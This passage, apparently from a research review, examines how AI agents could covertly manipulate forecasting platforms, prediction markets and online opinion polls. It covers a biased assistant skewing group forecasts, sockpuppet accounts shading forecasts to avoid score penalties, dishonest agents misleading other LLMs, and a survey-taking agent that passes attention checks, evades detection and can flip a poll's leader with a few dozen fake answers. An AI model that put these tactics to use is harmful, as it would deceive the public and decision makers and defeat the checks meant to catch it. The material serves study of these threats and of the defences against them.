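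The forum also does not combine its users' views into a group result. Each delta records a change in one person's view, and the 137 deltas did not alter any figure that a decision maker would use. On a panel, a persuaded expert's new answer could change the group's result.

A false panelist would also need to post far less than the Zurich team did. Filters that look for unusual posting speed would have almost nothing to detect in one account that submits a few answers over several weeks.

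## AI advice and AI entrants on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms, unlike r/ChangeMyView, score their members, which should penalize anyone who pushes a false forecast. Language models already take part openly as advisers to human forecasters and as bots with their own accounts. Their results in those roles give some idea of what an undisclosed model could do.

### Advice that helped individuals and hurt the group

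Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, gave 991 people recruited through Prolific an AI assistant to consult while they made forecasts. In November 2023, participants forecast six figures for the end of the year, including the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December and the price of a dollar in roubles. One group had GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster (someone with an exceptionally accurate forecasting record). A second group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

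When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 assistants for forecasts directly, the overconfident assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions, by 13 to 471 percent. The good assistant was closer on every question, with five forecasts too low and one too high.

The table shows how far off the human forecasters were, in a unit comparable across questions. Each group's aggregate is its median forecast.

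| Average error | Control | Good assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the overconfident assistant seems to have helped both individuals and the group. But one question had a large effect on this result. Some people asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, may have given the price of a bitcoin instead, a vastly smaller number. People with the overconfident assistant were less likely to give an answer that looked like a price.

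Without that question, people with the overconfident assistant were still 29 percent more accurate than the control group, but their median was nearly twice as far from the truth. The assistant probably kept some of them from making wild guesses, which greatly reduces the average error but hardly affects the median. It probably also pulled many ordinary forecasts upwards, which moves the median.

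Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, and they draw no firm conclusion about aggregates. The experiment had no group without AI, so the overconfident assistant cannot be compared with no assistant. People did not simply copy the assistant. Its forecast for refugees and migrants was almost six times the true number, yet its users were about as accurate on that question as the control group.

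The researchers call this assistant "noisy", but random noise would harm an aggregate much less. If bad advice moves each of 100 forecasters by 6 points, up or down at random, the errors mostly cancel out and the group's mean typically moves by only about 0.6 points. If the advice moves everyone up by 6 points, the mean and the median both rise by 6, however many forecasters there are.

The overconfident assistant's own forecasts were always too high, although it had no instructions to push forecasts upwards. An operator who wanted higher forecasts could build that bias into an assistant that many forecasters use, without any fake accounts. The forecasters who trusted it would get worse scores.

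### Bots that match the best people

Until recently, a language model entered as a forecaster would have been a weak one. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, a statistical tie.

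Four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot in the summer. Most bots were much worse than the top ten. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.1 points behind the professionals, so a platform that counted every bot equally could make its aggregate less accurate even if nobody tried to manipulate it.

The Metaculus Cup is a contest open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot named laertes led with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems took the top two places when the Cup ended in September, which AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) treats as a milestone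 for the new forecasting companies.

Most of the strongest AI forecasters are specialised systems. But in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them, and expects the general models to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. If they do, an operator would need little more than a subscription to run a forecaster of that standard.

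All of these bots were declared, but an undeclared one could earn the same scores. A track record is often the best evidence others have of whether an anonymous forecaster is worth listening to. A covert participant could build trust as the AI advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments did, by forecasting honestly for months before misleading readers on the question its operator cared about. Until then, its good forecasts would make the platform more accurate.

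Until November 2024, Metaculus also published the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (an average squared error, where lower is better) was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary Community Prediction, so the extra weighting improved accuracy very little. The Community Prediction is a median that gives equal weight to forecasts made at the same time, regardless of the forecasters' records. A good record therefore now gives a covert participant influence over readers but no extra weight in the median.

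### What Metaculus allows

In October 2025, Metaculus excluded bots from its aggregates by default. Under that setting, even the bots that did so well in the Cup would not have changed the Community Prediction.

Metaculus runs separate tournaments for bots, with stricter rules. The spring 2026 tournament, which had a prize pool of $58,000, allowed no human involvement in the forecasts and only one prize-eligible bot per user. Developers had to let Metaculus inspect their code. Bots had to post a comment explaining each forecast, so AI-written rationales are a normal part of these tournaments.

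For human entrants, the main protection against duplicate accounts is the ban on entering a competition under several identities. Metaculus voids all the entries of anyone who breaks it, and can require winners to prove their identity and submit tax forms before it pays them. These rules give honest competitors good reason to use one account, but an operator who wants to influence a forecast can avoid the identity and tax checks by not winning. Opening an account is free, and the platform's rules don't include figures on how often it has caught people with several.

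Comments have looser rules. The September 2025 version of the community guidelines forbids impersonation, and moderators may ask for identifying information when someone claims to be a person they are not. The guidelines have no rule on comments written by AI. They recommend that forecasters mention conflicts of interest when discussing how a question should resolve, but do not require it. A lobbyist could probably post AI-written rationales under an ordinary username without breaking these guidelines, as long as the lobbyist didn't claim a false identity.

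The rule that human competitors may use AI only if the final forecast is their own decision is also hard to police. Someone who reads a model's answer, agrees with it and enters it has arguably followed the rule, and someone who enters it without thinking has not, but their submissions would look the same.

### The price of a false forecast

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a yes-or-no question, its Baseline score works out as

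score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

where *p* is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. The score is "proper", which means that people do best on average by reporting what they believe.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a forecaster who believes an event is 80 percent likely. The first two rows below come from that example, and the last two apply the same formula to larger distortions.

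| Forecast entered | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 70% | +48 | −74 | +24 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −132 | +68 | −92 |

An account loses 120 points on average by reversing its forecast, but only about 4 by shading it 10 percentage points. For small distortions, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the honest forecast. Ten accounts that each shade by 10 percentage points would together lose about 37 points, less than a third of what one account loses by reversing its forecast. As in the earlier example of twenty experts, a small lie can move a median as far as a large one.

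An operator can reduce the score penalty further by entering the false forecast only briefly. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score from a question's opening to its scheduled close. On a year-long question, an account that enters the false 20 percent for one week and the honest 80 percent for the rest loses only about 2.3 points on average. The Community Prediction favours recent forecasts, so the false one would carry extra weight during that week. This would suit an operator who needs the figure to be wrong on a particular day, such as the day an analyst copies it into a report.

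Some contests also stop counting forecasts toward prizes long before the questions close. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, the forecasts standing on 17 January determined the rankings and how $10,000 in prizes was divided. Entrants could keep updating all year, but later forecasts affected only the site's leaderboards, so an entrant could submit a false forecast then without risking prize money.

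Metaculus uses the Peer score in most current tournaments, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the question. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a sockpuppet's bad forecast raises the scores of the honest forecasters. A competitor's share of the prizes depends on the square of their total score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. A disposable account with a negative total therefore has no prize money or reputation to lose by forecasting badly.

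Scoring is therefore a serious deterrent mainly for people who want to win or keep a good record. It deters a covert participant that is still building trust much more than one that is ready to use that trust to steer a forecast.

Scoring gives honest forecasters a reason to check the rationales they read, because believing a false one will usually lose them points. But copying the Community Prediction often improves their scores too, since it beats most individuals. Some tournament questions discourage copying by giving extra weight to forecasts made while the Community Prediction is hidden. Once it is revealed, forecasters who copy it also copy any distortion in it.

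### Forecasters who barely moved

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023) suggests that skilled forecasters can be very hard to persuade. Over several months in 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophe. They worked alone and then in teams, with rewards for persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts.

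The two groups exchanged millions of words but converged very little. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster.

This is much less movement than in the persuasion experiments, where a single conversation with an AI moved members of the public by about 13 points. Those people were rating policies they may never have thought much about, whereas many of the tournament's participants had probably heard the main arguments about existential risk before, and no outcome in the near future could settle who was right. The tournament also tested arguments between people in 2022, so it cannot show how the same forecasters would respond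 to a current model. But it gives reason to doubt that a covert participant could shift experienced forecasters much on a subject they already know well, although a participant that added false forecasts directly would not need to persuade them.

### AI forecasters that read one another

AI forecasters may revise their forecasts more readily. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a process similar to a two-round Delphi study. The models answered 202 questions from a Metaculus bot tournament, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and answered again. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

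The exchange reduced error by about 4 percent in groups of three different models with the same background information. When each model had different information, the gain was similar in size but not statistically significant. Groups made up of three copies of one model did not improve and may have become slightly worse. The one significant result is fragile because the researchers ran four main tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, it makes sense that a model would gain little from an exchange with copies of itself.

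Copies influence each other even when they have nothing new to contribute. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three agents on 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. When all three had the same evidence, one exchange of forecasts and reasons cut the variance between their answers by at least 90 percent. Splitting some of the evidence among them by relevance limited the drop to 73 percent.

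Agents whose private evidence came from a random split converged about as much as those with identical evidence, so private evidence alone was not enough to prevent herding, although Li and colleagues conclude that it protects against it. Most of the benefit of communication seems to have come from the written reasons, since agents that saw only one another's forecasts ended up slightly less accurate than agents that exchanged nothing.

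The paper's best system also combines the final forecasts in a way that would be easy to exploit. It gives more weight to agents whose forecasts are further from 50 percent, on the assumption that they have better evidence. This worked well with honest agents, whose more extreme forecasts were more often right. But if two honest agents forecast 30 percent and a dishonest one forecasts 99 percent, the formula gives a combined forecast of 96 percent. The plain average would be 53 percent, and the median would be 30 percent.

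Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied dishonest agents in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. A model read answers and reasons from five other agents before giving its own answer. The researchers told between zero and five of these agents to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading agents, but their accuracy collapsed with three. When all five were misleading, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell below 10 percent.

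A majority vote among the five agents would also fail once three of them were lying, so the models' failure at that point was not unusual. The effect of style was more worrying. A single misleading agent did more damage when it wrote three paragraphs than when it wrote one sentence. On one set of questions that could be answered from the supplied text, the longer argument cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small Chinese model, by about 10 percentage points. That model also did worse when three misleading agents stressed their expertise or logic. More capable agents were also more misleading.

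This study used test questions with known answers, not forecasts, and its models were small or old by 2026 standards. A reasoning model had a similar weakness, but today's leading models might do better. The problem could also be worse in forecasting, because a model cannot check a claim about the future against a known answer.

If these results carry over, a false rationale on a forecasting platform could reach both the people who read it and the AI assistants that some of them use to collect and summarise the discussion. An argument that would not mislead a veteran forecaster might still mislead the forecaster's assistant. Schneider and Schramm used a model to summarise Metaculus comments and gave the summaries to their AI forecasters. The summaries made no significant difference to accuracy, but the researchers had not planted any misleading comments.

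## Random trades in 817 prediction markets

On a forecasting platform, someone who submits a false forecast loses points, which matters little if the account is disposable. In a prediction market, they lose money, which other traders can earn by correcting the price. Many economists have expected this incentive to defeat manipulation quickly. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this by placing random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users bet on questions written by other users. The betting involved no AI, but the results show how well other traders correct prices after bets that aren't based on any information.

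### How a bet moves the price

On Manifold, a program called an automated market maker holds a stock of shares and trades with anyone. A yes share pays 1 mana, the site's own currency, if the event happens, and a no share pays 1 mana if not. If the program holds *y* yes shares and *n* no shares, the price of a yes share is *n*/(*n* + *y*), so yes shares cost more as they become scarce.

When a trader spends *x* mana on yes shares, the program creates *x* new shares of each kind and adds them to its stock. It then hands over *q* yes shares, choosing *q* so that the product of the two stocks stays the same:

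(y + x − q)(n + x) = yn

Manifold uses a slightly more general formula for markets that do not open at 50 percent.

Suppose the program starts with 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, which gives a price of 50 percent. A trader who spends 105.5 mana receives 201 yes shares and pushes the price to 55 percent. Anyone who believes the chance is 50 percent can then buy 201 no shares for 95.5 mana, which returns the price to 50 percent. If that belief is right, those shares are worth 100.5 mana on average, so the second trader's expected profit is 5 mana, the same as the first trader's expected loss.

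Correcting the price therefore earns only a small profit. During the experiment a dollar bought 100 mana, so the profit in this example is worth about five cents, and the corrector has to tie up almost a dollar until the question resolves. The manipulator stakes slightly more than a dollar but expects to lose only about 5 percent of it. Pushing the price twice as far would roughly quadruple the expected loss. Metaculus' scoring rule similarly penalizes larger distortions disproportionately.

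### Why traders stop before the price is right

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders disagree about the probability, dislike risk and have limited money. After someone pushes the price up, traders who think the event unlikely buy more No shares and those who think it likely hold fewer Yes shares, which pushes the price back down. But each extra No share adds to its owner's risk, and the profit from buying another shrinks as the price falls, so traders stop before undoing the whole shift. In a simulation, 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0 to 100 percent undid about 40 percent of a 5-point shift, and 61 traders undid 82 percent.

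Traders may also treat the false price as information. The model allows for this by giving each trader the belief

λp + (1 − λ)π

where π is the trader's own estimate, *p* is the market price and λ is the weight on the price. With 11 traders and λ at 0.8, they undid only 16 percent of the shift. When λ is 1, traders believe whatever the price implies and nobody corrects it.

### What remained after two months

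Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each of 817 markets to receive a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5, or no bet. The questions covered subjects such as AI, American politics, the war in Ukraine and Taylor Swift. Every market had at least 10 traders, and the average was 27. The researchers left out markets that would have cost more than 200 mana, or two dollars, to move by 5 points. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

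The bets opened a 10-point gap between the average price in the markets they pushed up and the average in those they pushed down. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The 60-day figure is the least certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points.

Much of the trading on Manifold comes from bots that look for mispriced markets, but they left most of the distortion in place. On many questions, a price of 55 percent looks as plausible as 50, so a trader without better information has no reason to correct it. Manifold's prices are well calibrated, in that events priced at about 40 percent have happened about 40 percent of the time. But calibration is an average over many markets, so it does not show that any particular price is hard to move.

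The gap that remained after a week was smaller in some kinds of market than in others. The table gives it in percentage points. Each row after the first compares markets at or above the median with those below it.

| Feature of the market | Gap where present or high | Gap where absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 |
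| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |

All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, but only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5 percent level. The pattern for the number of traders is more convincing because it continues as that number rises. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, other people's trades undid 37 percent of the shift within a week, compared with 25 percent across all markets.

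A Metaculus forecast probably helps protect a market because it gives traders something other than the price to rely on. That protection depends on the forecast's quality, and covert accounts might manipulate the forecast too.

### The same test with dollars

Manifold later opened markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets in 110 of these markets, moving each price up or down by 4 points. The 8-point gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down fell to 5.9 points after one day (73 percent of the original gap) and 4.6 points after six (58 percent).

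Prices seem to have corrected faster in the Sweepcash markets, which used real money, than in the mana markets, but the Sweepcash markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders undid 43 percent of the shift in the Sweepcash markets and 51 percent in the mana markets. Real money made no obvious difference in these active markets.

The average bet was $15.72. In a market correctly priced near 50 percent, a bet of that size would lose only about 60 cents on average. The experiment did not include the very large markets on sites such as Polymarket, where moving the price by the same amount costs far more. Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests that a shift there might last longer, because it would also cost more to undo.

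### Why earlier manipulators had less success

Camerer (1998) placed large random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Some of this reversal was automatic, because racetrack odds depend directly on the money in the betting pool and cancelling the bets removed Camerer's money. Rasooly and Rozzi also point out that races happen constantly, so bettors may largely agree on what a horse's odds should be. That agreement would make them quicker to notice a wrong price than traders facing a one-off question about a war.

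In a laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some traders a bonus that depended on the median price. The other traders compensated for it, and prices stayed about as accurate as before. But Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) note in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* that everyone in earlier laboratory studies of this kind knew manipulators were present. Traders on Manifold had not been warned. Laboratory results are also mixed, since manipulators in a 2013 experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter made prices completely uninformative.

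Limits on stakes also protected older real-money markets. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) observes that much of the evidence for their accuracy comes from markets that strictly limited how much one person could stake. Without such limits, one rich trader can hold a price away from the truth for longer, especially if other traders partly follow the price.

Some market prices stay wrong even when nobody manipulates them. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, even though better-informed traders could have profited by correcting the error. Such errors last when few people both know the price is wrong and care enough to trade.

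### When people suspect the price

A manipulator can also do harm without moving the price, by making people distrust it. Choo and colleagues tested this in 196 laboratory markets. In each one, eight students traded three securities for two minutes. Each security represented a possible state of an imaginary world, and only the security for the true state paid out. Half the traders could rule out one false state and half could rule out the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true one.

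Four more students played managers, who saw the prices and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 points if the group chose the policy that fitted the true state, lost 400 if it chose either of the others, and earned 100 if it kept the status quo. In some markets, two of the traders were manipulators, who would receive 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether manipulators were active. In the rest, managers knew only that there was a 50 percent chance they were.

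When there were no manipulators, prices were equally good in both kinds of session. The true state's security had the highest price in 93 percent of markets when everyone knew there were no manipulators and in 95 percent when they did not. But managers who knew voted 89 percent of the time for the policy that the prices favoured, while those who did not know did so only 76 percent of the time. The suspicious managers' votes were worth 237 points on average, 63 percent of the 374 they would have earned by always following the highest price.

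That comparison is a little unfair to the managers because they could not know that those markets were clean. But in the sessions where they were unsure, they also did badly across all the markets, including the manipulated ones. Following the price every time would have earned an average of 242 points, while their votes work out to about 146. In the manipulated markets, managers would have done better to keep the status quo every time, because many voted against prices that were still right more often than not.

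These participants were students making abstract decisions, and professionals who use a market regularly might learn how far to trust it. Still, an operator who wants officials to disregard an accurate forecast might need only a credible rumour that bots have infiltrated the market. *When Predictions Become News* makes a similar argument about elections. It says that successful manipulation is rare and that there is little evidence of any effect on voters, but warns that even a brief distortion could set off accusations of foreign interference.

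### Money at risk as a defence

Language models make it cheap to run many accounts, but splitting a purchase among them does not make the shares cost less. It might make one person's bet look like many people's opinion, which could lead other traders to give the price more weight.

The cost protects some markets more than others. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) linked 173.7 million trades to news articles from 2024 and 2025 and found that journalists cited a market's odds about 33 percent more often in the days after a large, one-sided price movement. The same news could have caused both the movement and the articles, so this does not show that manipulation leads to more coverage.

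Ibrahim and Zaki also took the typical amount of trading needed for a 5-point price movement and divided it by the share of such movements that journalists later cited. The result was between $0.7 million and $1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because the markets that are cheap to move rarely appear in the news. This is the value of the trades, not the manipulator's loss, but a company or government with enough at stake could afford even a loss of that size. The false number also remains in published articles after the market has corrected it.

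The money does not deter manipulators when manipulation is profitable. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes traders who gained $8.2 million on Polymarket's five-minute contracts in periods when someone had manipulated the price reading that determined payouts. The signs of manipulation largely disappeared after Polymarket began using an average over the final 60 seconds. People who quote market odds could also average them over several days, but that would do little against distortions that last for weeks, as those on Manifold did.

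### Comments and AI traders

Comments cost an operator almost nothing. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a persuasive comment would work by raising λ, the weight that traders give to the price, or by changing traders' own estimates. Either would leave fewer people willing to bet against the false price. Markets with many comments resisted manipulation better, but this is not evidence against the mechanism, because the comments there were probably a sign that many people were paying attention. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest testing "manipulation through buzz" but did not test it.

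More recent work leaves the question open. *The Conversation Turns First* (Sultan and Morstatter, 2026) analysed 63,720 comments from non-political Polymarket markets. In periods when a market was moving and people were commenting, the amount of discussion predicted heavy trading almost as well as past trading did. The comments' content helped only slightly in predicting which outcome people would buy. The study did not separate AI-written comments from human ones, and traders and commenters may have reacted to the same events.

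In Galanis' *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), all the traders were language models. They traded in groups of three in 1,772 experimental markets, and each model held part of the information needed to answer the question. Letting them post public comments made no detectable difference to accuracy. They usually kept most of what they knew out of their comments, and sometimes misled the others. This is weak evidence about covert persuasion, because each model was trading for its own profit and none was working for an outsider who wanted a false price.

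AI traders could also make markets harder to manipulate. A profit of five cents is too small to interest most people, but a program watching thousands of markets could earn it many times, if the model costs little enough to run. Such traders are becoming ordinary customers. In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting users' AI agents trade event contracts through Kalshi, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*.

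Whether language model traders would correct a false price depends on whether they can tell it is false. Galanis started markets at 30, 50 or 70 percent, which resembles a manipulator moving the price before trading begins. On average, the starting price did not detectably affect accuracy. It did matter on the hardest puzzle, where traders had to reason about what the others knew. In the typical market on that puzzle, the final probability of the right answer was only 50 percent. Newer models tested by Galanis in April 2026 did better on the easier puzzles but not on that one.

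## An AI agent that answers opinion surveys

Online surveys often pay participants, whereas moving a market price costs money. Survey companies pay panel members a dollar or two to answer questionnaires, then sell the results to pollsters, businesses and academics. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI agent could pass for a panel member.

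### What the agent did

The agent had two parts. One read each survey page, including pictures and video, and entered the answers with humanlike mouse movements, reading pauses and typing errors. The other was a language model, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini, which chose the answers. For each survey, a program gave the model an invented person's age, gender, race, education, income, state and party, and kept a record of earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. The instructions were about 500 words long and did not cover how to answer particular questions.

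Researchers use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a certain option, to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood took 20 of them from published research and had the agent answer each one as 300 invented people. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent always typed 17. It also declined 97.7 percent of tasks that are easy for a model but too hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

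The agent's disguise was imperfect because it knew about 75 percent of American state capitals, far more than most people do. The pass rate measures only how convincing its answers were, because Westwood saved time by collecting most answers straight from the language model and demonstrating the mouse movements and typing separately. The agent did enter answers on pages protected by reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from programs, but Westwood did not use the black-market services that solve such tests.

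Completing a survey cost about five cents, while human participants typically earn $1.50.

Adding one instruction made the agent's answers partisan. Without it, 38.3 percent of the invented people chose the Republican candidate when asked about the 2028 presidential election. That share rose to 97.3 percent when Westwood told the model to favour Republicans and fell to 1 percent when the instruction was to favour Democrats. The invented people still reported their assigned parties, so a pollster checking the sample's political balance would have seen nothing unusual.

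### Seventeen answers in a poll of 1,600

Westwood calculated the agent's effect on polls using seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, without putting the agent into a real poll. Between 10 and 52 false responses, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead.

Those polls had 1,599 respondents on average. Suppose a poll of 1,600 finds 784 people for one candidate and 768 for the other (49 percent to 48). The leader is only 16 people ahead, so 17 false responses for the other candidate would reverse the lead, 785 to 784. Rounded to whole percentages, the result would still be 49 to 48, with the candidates reversed. At five cents each, the false responses would cost 85 cents. Reversing a 3-point lead in the same poll would take 49 false responses.

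The new result would not look suspicious, because chance alone typically moves the lead in a poll of this size by 2 or 3 points. For the same reason, a careful reader would treat both versions as a tie. Westwood calculated that putting the new leader ahead by more than the poll's margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 false responses. Averaging several polls gives only a little protection. In a simulation of ten polls of 1,500 people, adding fewer than 30 false responses to each of five polls made a narrow lead in the average look like a tie.

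Getting the agents into the sample is harder than getting them to answer the questions. If a company picks 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, an operator needs about 1,060 false accounts to expect 17 of them in the poll. The operator would need fewer if agents accepted every invitation and many people did not. Westwood thinks polls that anyone can join through an open online link are the most exposed, and polls that choose people by random telephone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune.

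### How survey companies responded

Several replies focused on this difficulty. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon argued that Westwood had shown what an agent could do, not that agents were doing it. Gordon works for Prolific, which can track an account's devices and behaviour over months. Leib Litman, a cofounder of its competitor CloudResearch, compared Westwood's test to taking money from a piggy bank instead of a bank vault, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

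In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link from one that keeps an account in a managed panel undetected. Westwood showed only the first, but rigging a panel-based poll would require the second. Westwood published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them, so their other objection, that Westwood withheld the code, is only partly right.

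In *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), the panel company Verasight says it requires members to have a phone number from a paid American carrier and personal details that match public records, and limits how many surveys they can take. Creating a thousand fake members who meet these requirements would be expensive. Buying access to real people's accounts might be easier, since Litman found people on Facebook trading account numbers for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

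Prolific also paid for a study of how common agents are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. It detected agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses from MTurk and in at most 1 percent elsewhere, and most of them looked more like scripted bots than language models. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), concluded in *The AI agent debate in online research* that the threat was for now "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms researchers use.

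The study relied on Prolific's own detection tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders could not test the tool. Four of the five agents in the trial were ordinary commercial products, so the trial is weaker evidence about agents built to avoid detection.

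### Testing the defences on seven platforms

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports a more open study by university researchers. They first gave 12 detection tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person. Several tests were useless because agents passed them or too many people failed. Five worked well. One checked for unnatural typing, one tested for knowledge that few people have, two hid instructions in transparent text that only a program would read, and the last was a version of reCAPTCHA that scores behaviour in the background.

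| Where respondents came from | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The rate on Prolific was not significantly higher than the rate in person. This is reassuring about the experiments by Yan and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues, which recruited participants there, although both collected their data at other times. The higher rates are not a direct count of agents, because people at home can also fail by looking up an answer or pasting text.

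Odd data can mislead researchers in the same way. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that unusual response times in one of their Prolific datasets came from bots. After Chetverikov disputed this in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, they conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that such patterns were not enough to show that bots were responsible.

Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every agent that worked without human help or inside knowledge. These included commercial agents with an improved version of Westwood's instructions and agents that six outside experts had designed to escape detection. Another expert, who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that the tests never caught, although the expert did not try to beat reCAPTCHA. This agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and each run cost $6.23,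 while participants earned $1.

Zhang and colleagues reason that nobody could make money that way, but an operator who wants to change a poll does not need to profit from the participants' fees. Even at $6.23 each, the 17 responses in the example would cost about $106. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often is therefore a better defence against such an operator than the cost of running the agent.

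Reading the answers is a less dependable way to find agents. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that software for recognising AI-written text easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole person. Combining several behavioural clues worked better. *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities* (Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026) recommends tests based on the limits of human reasoning, where an agent could give itself away by outperforming people.

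### When real participants use AI

Many people who use AI in surveys are genuine participants looking for help. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways language models can affect a study. In "partial mediation", a person uses a model for part of the work, such as translating a question or improving an answer's wording. In "full delegation", an agent completes the whole study. "Spillover" occurs when people behave differently because they expect AI to be involved, even if it isn't. For example, they might trust a partner less or add spelling mistakes to seem human.

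In a pilot study on Prolific, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of the answers were plainly AI-written, but people can also copy a question to translate it or paste an answer they wrote elsewhere. The 2025 paper also refers to "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45 percent of submissions, a stronger claim than the pilot supports. The 2026 version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, reports only the copying and pasting.

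For the main study, the researchers added several defences:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Two reCAPTCHA checkpoints | 0.2% could not continue |
| Background reCAPTCHA score | 2.7% scored below the researchers' threshold |
| Hidden text telling programs to write "hazelnut" | 1.6% wrote it |
| Blocking copying and pasting | 4.7% tried to copy or paste |

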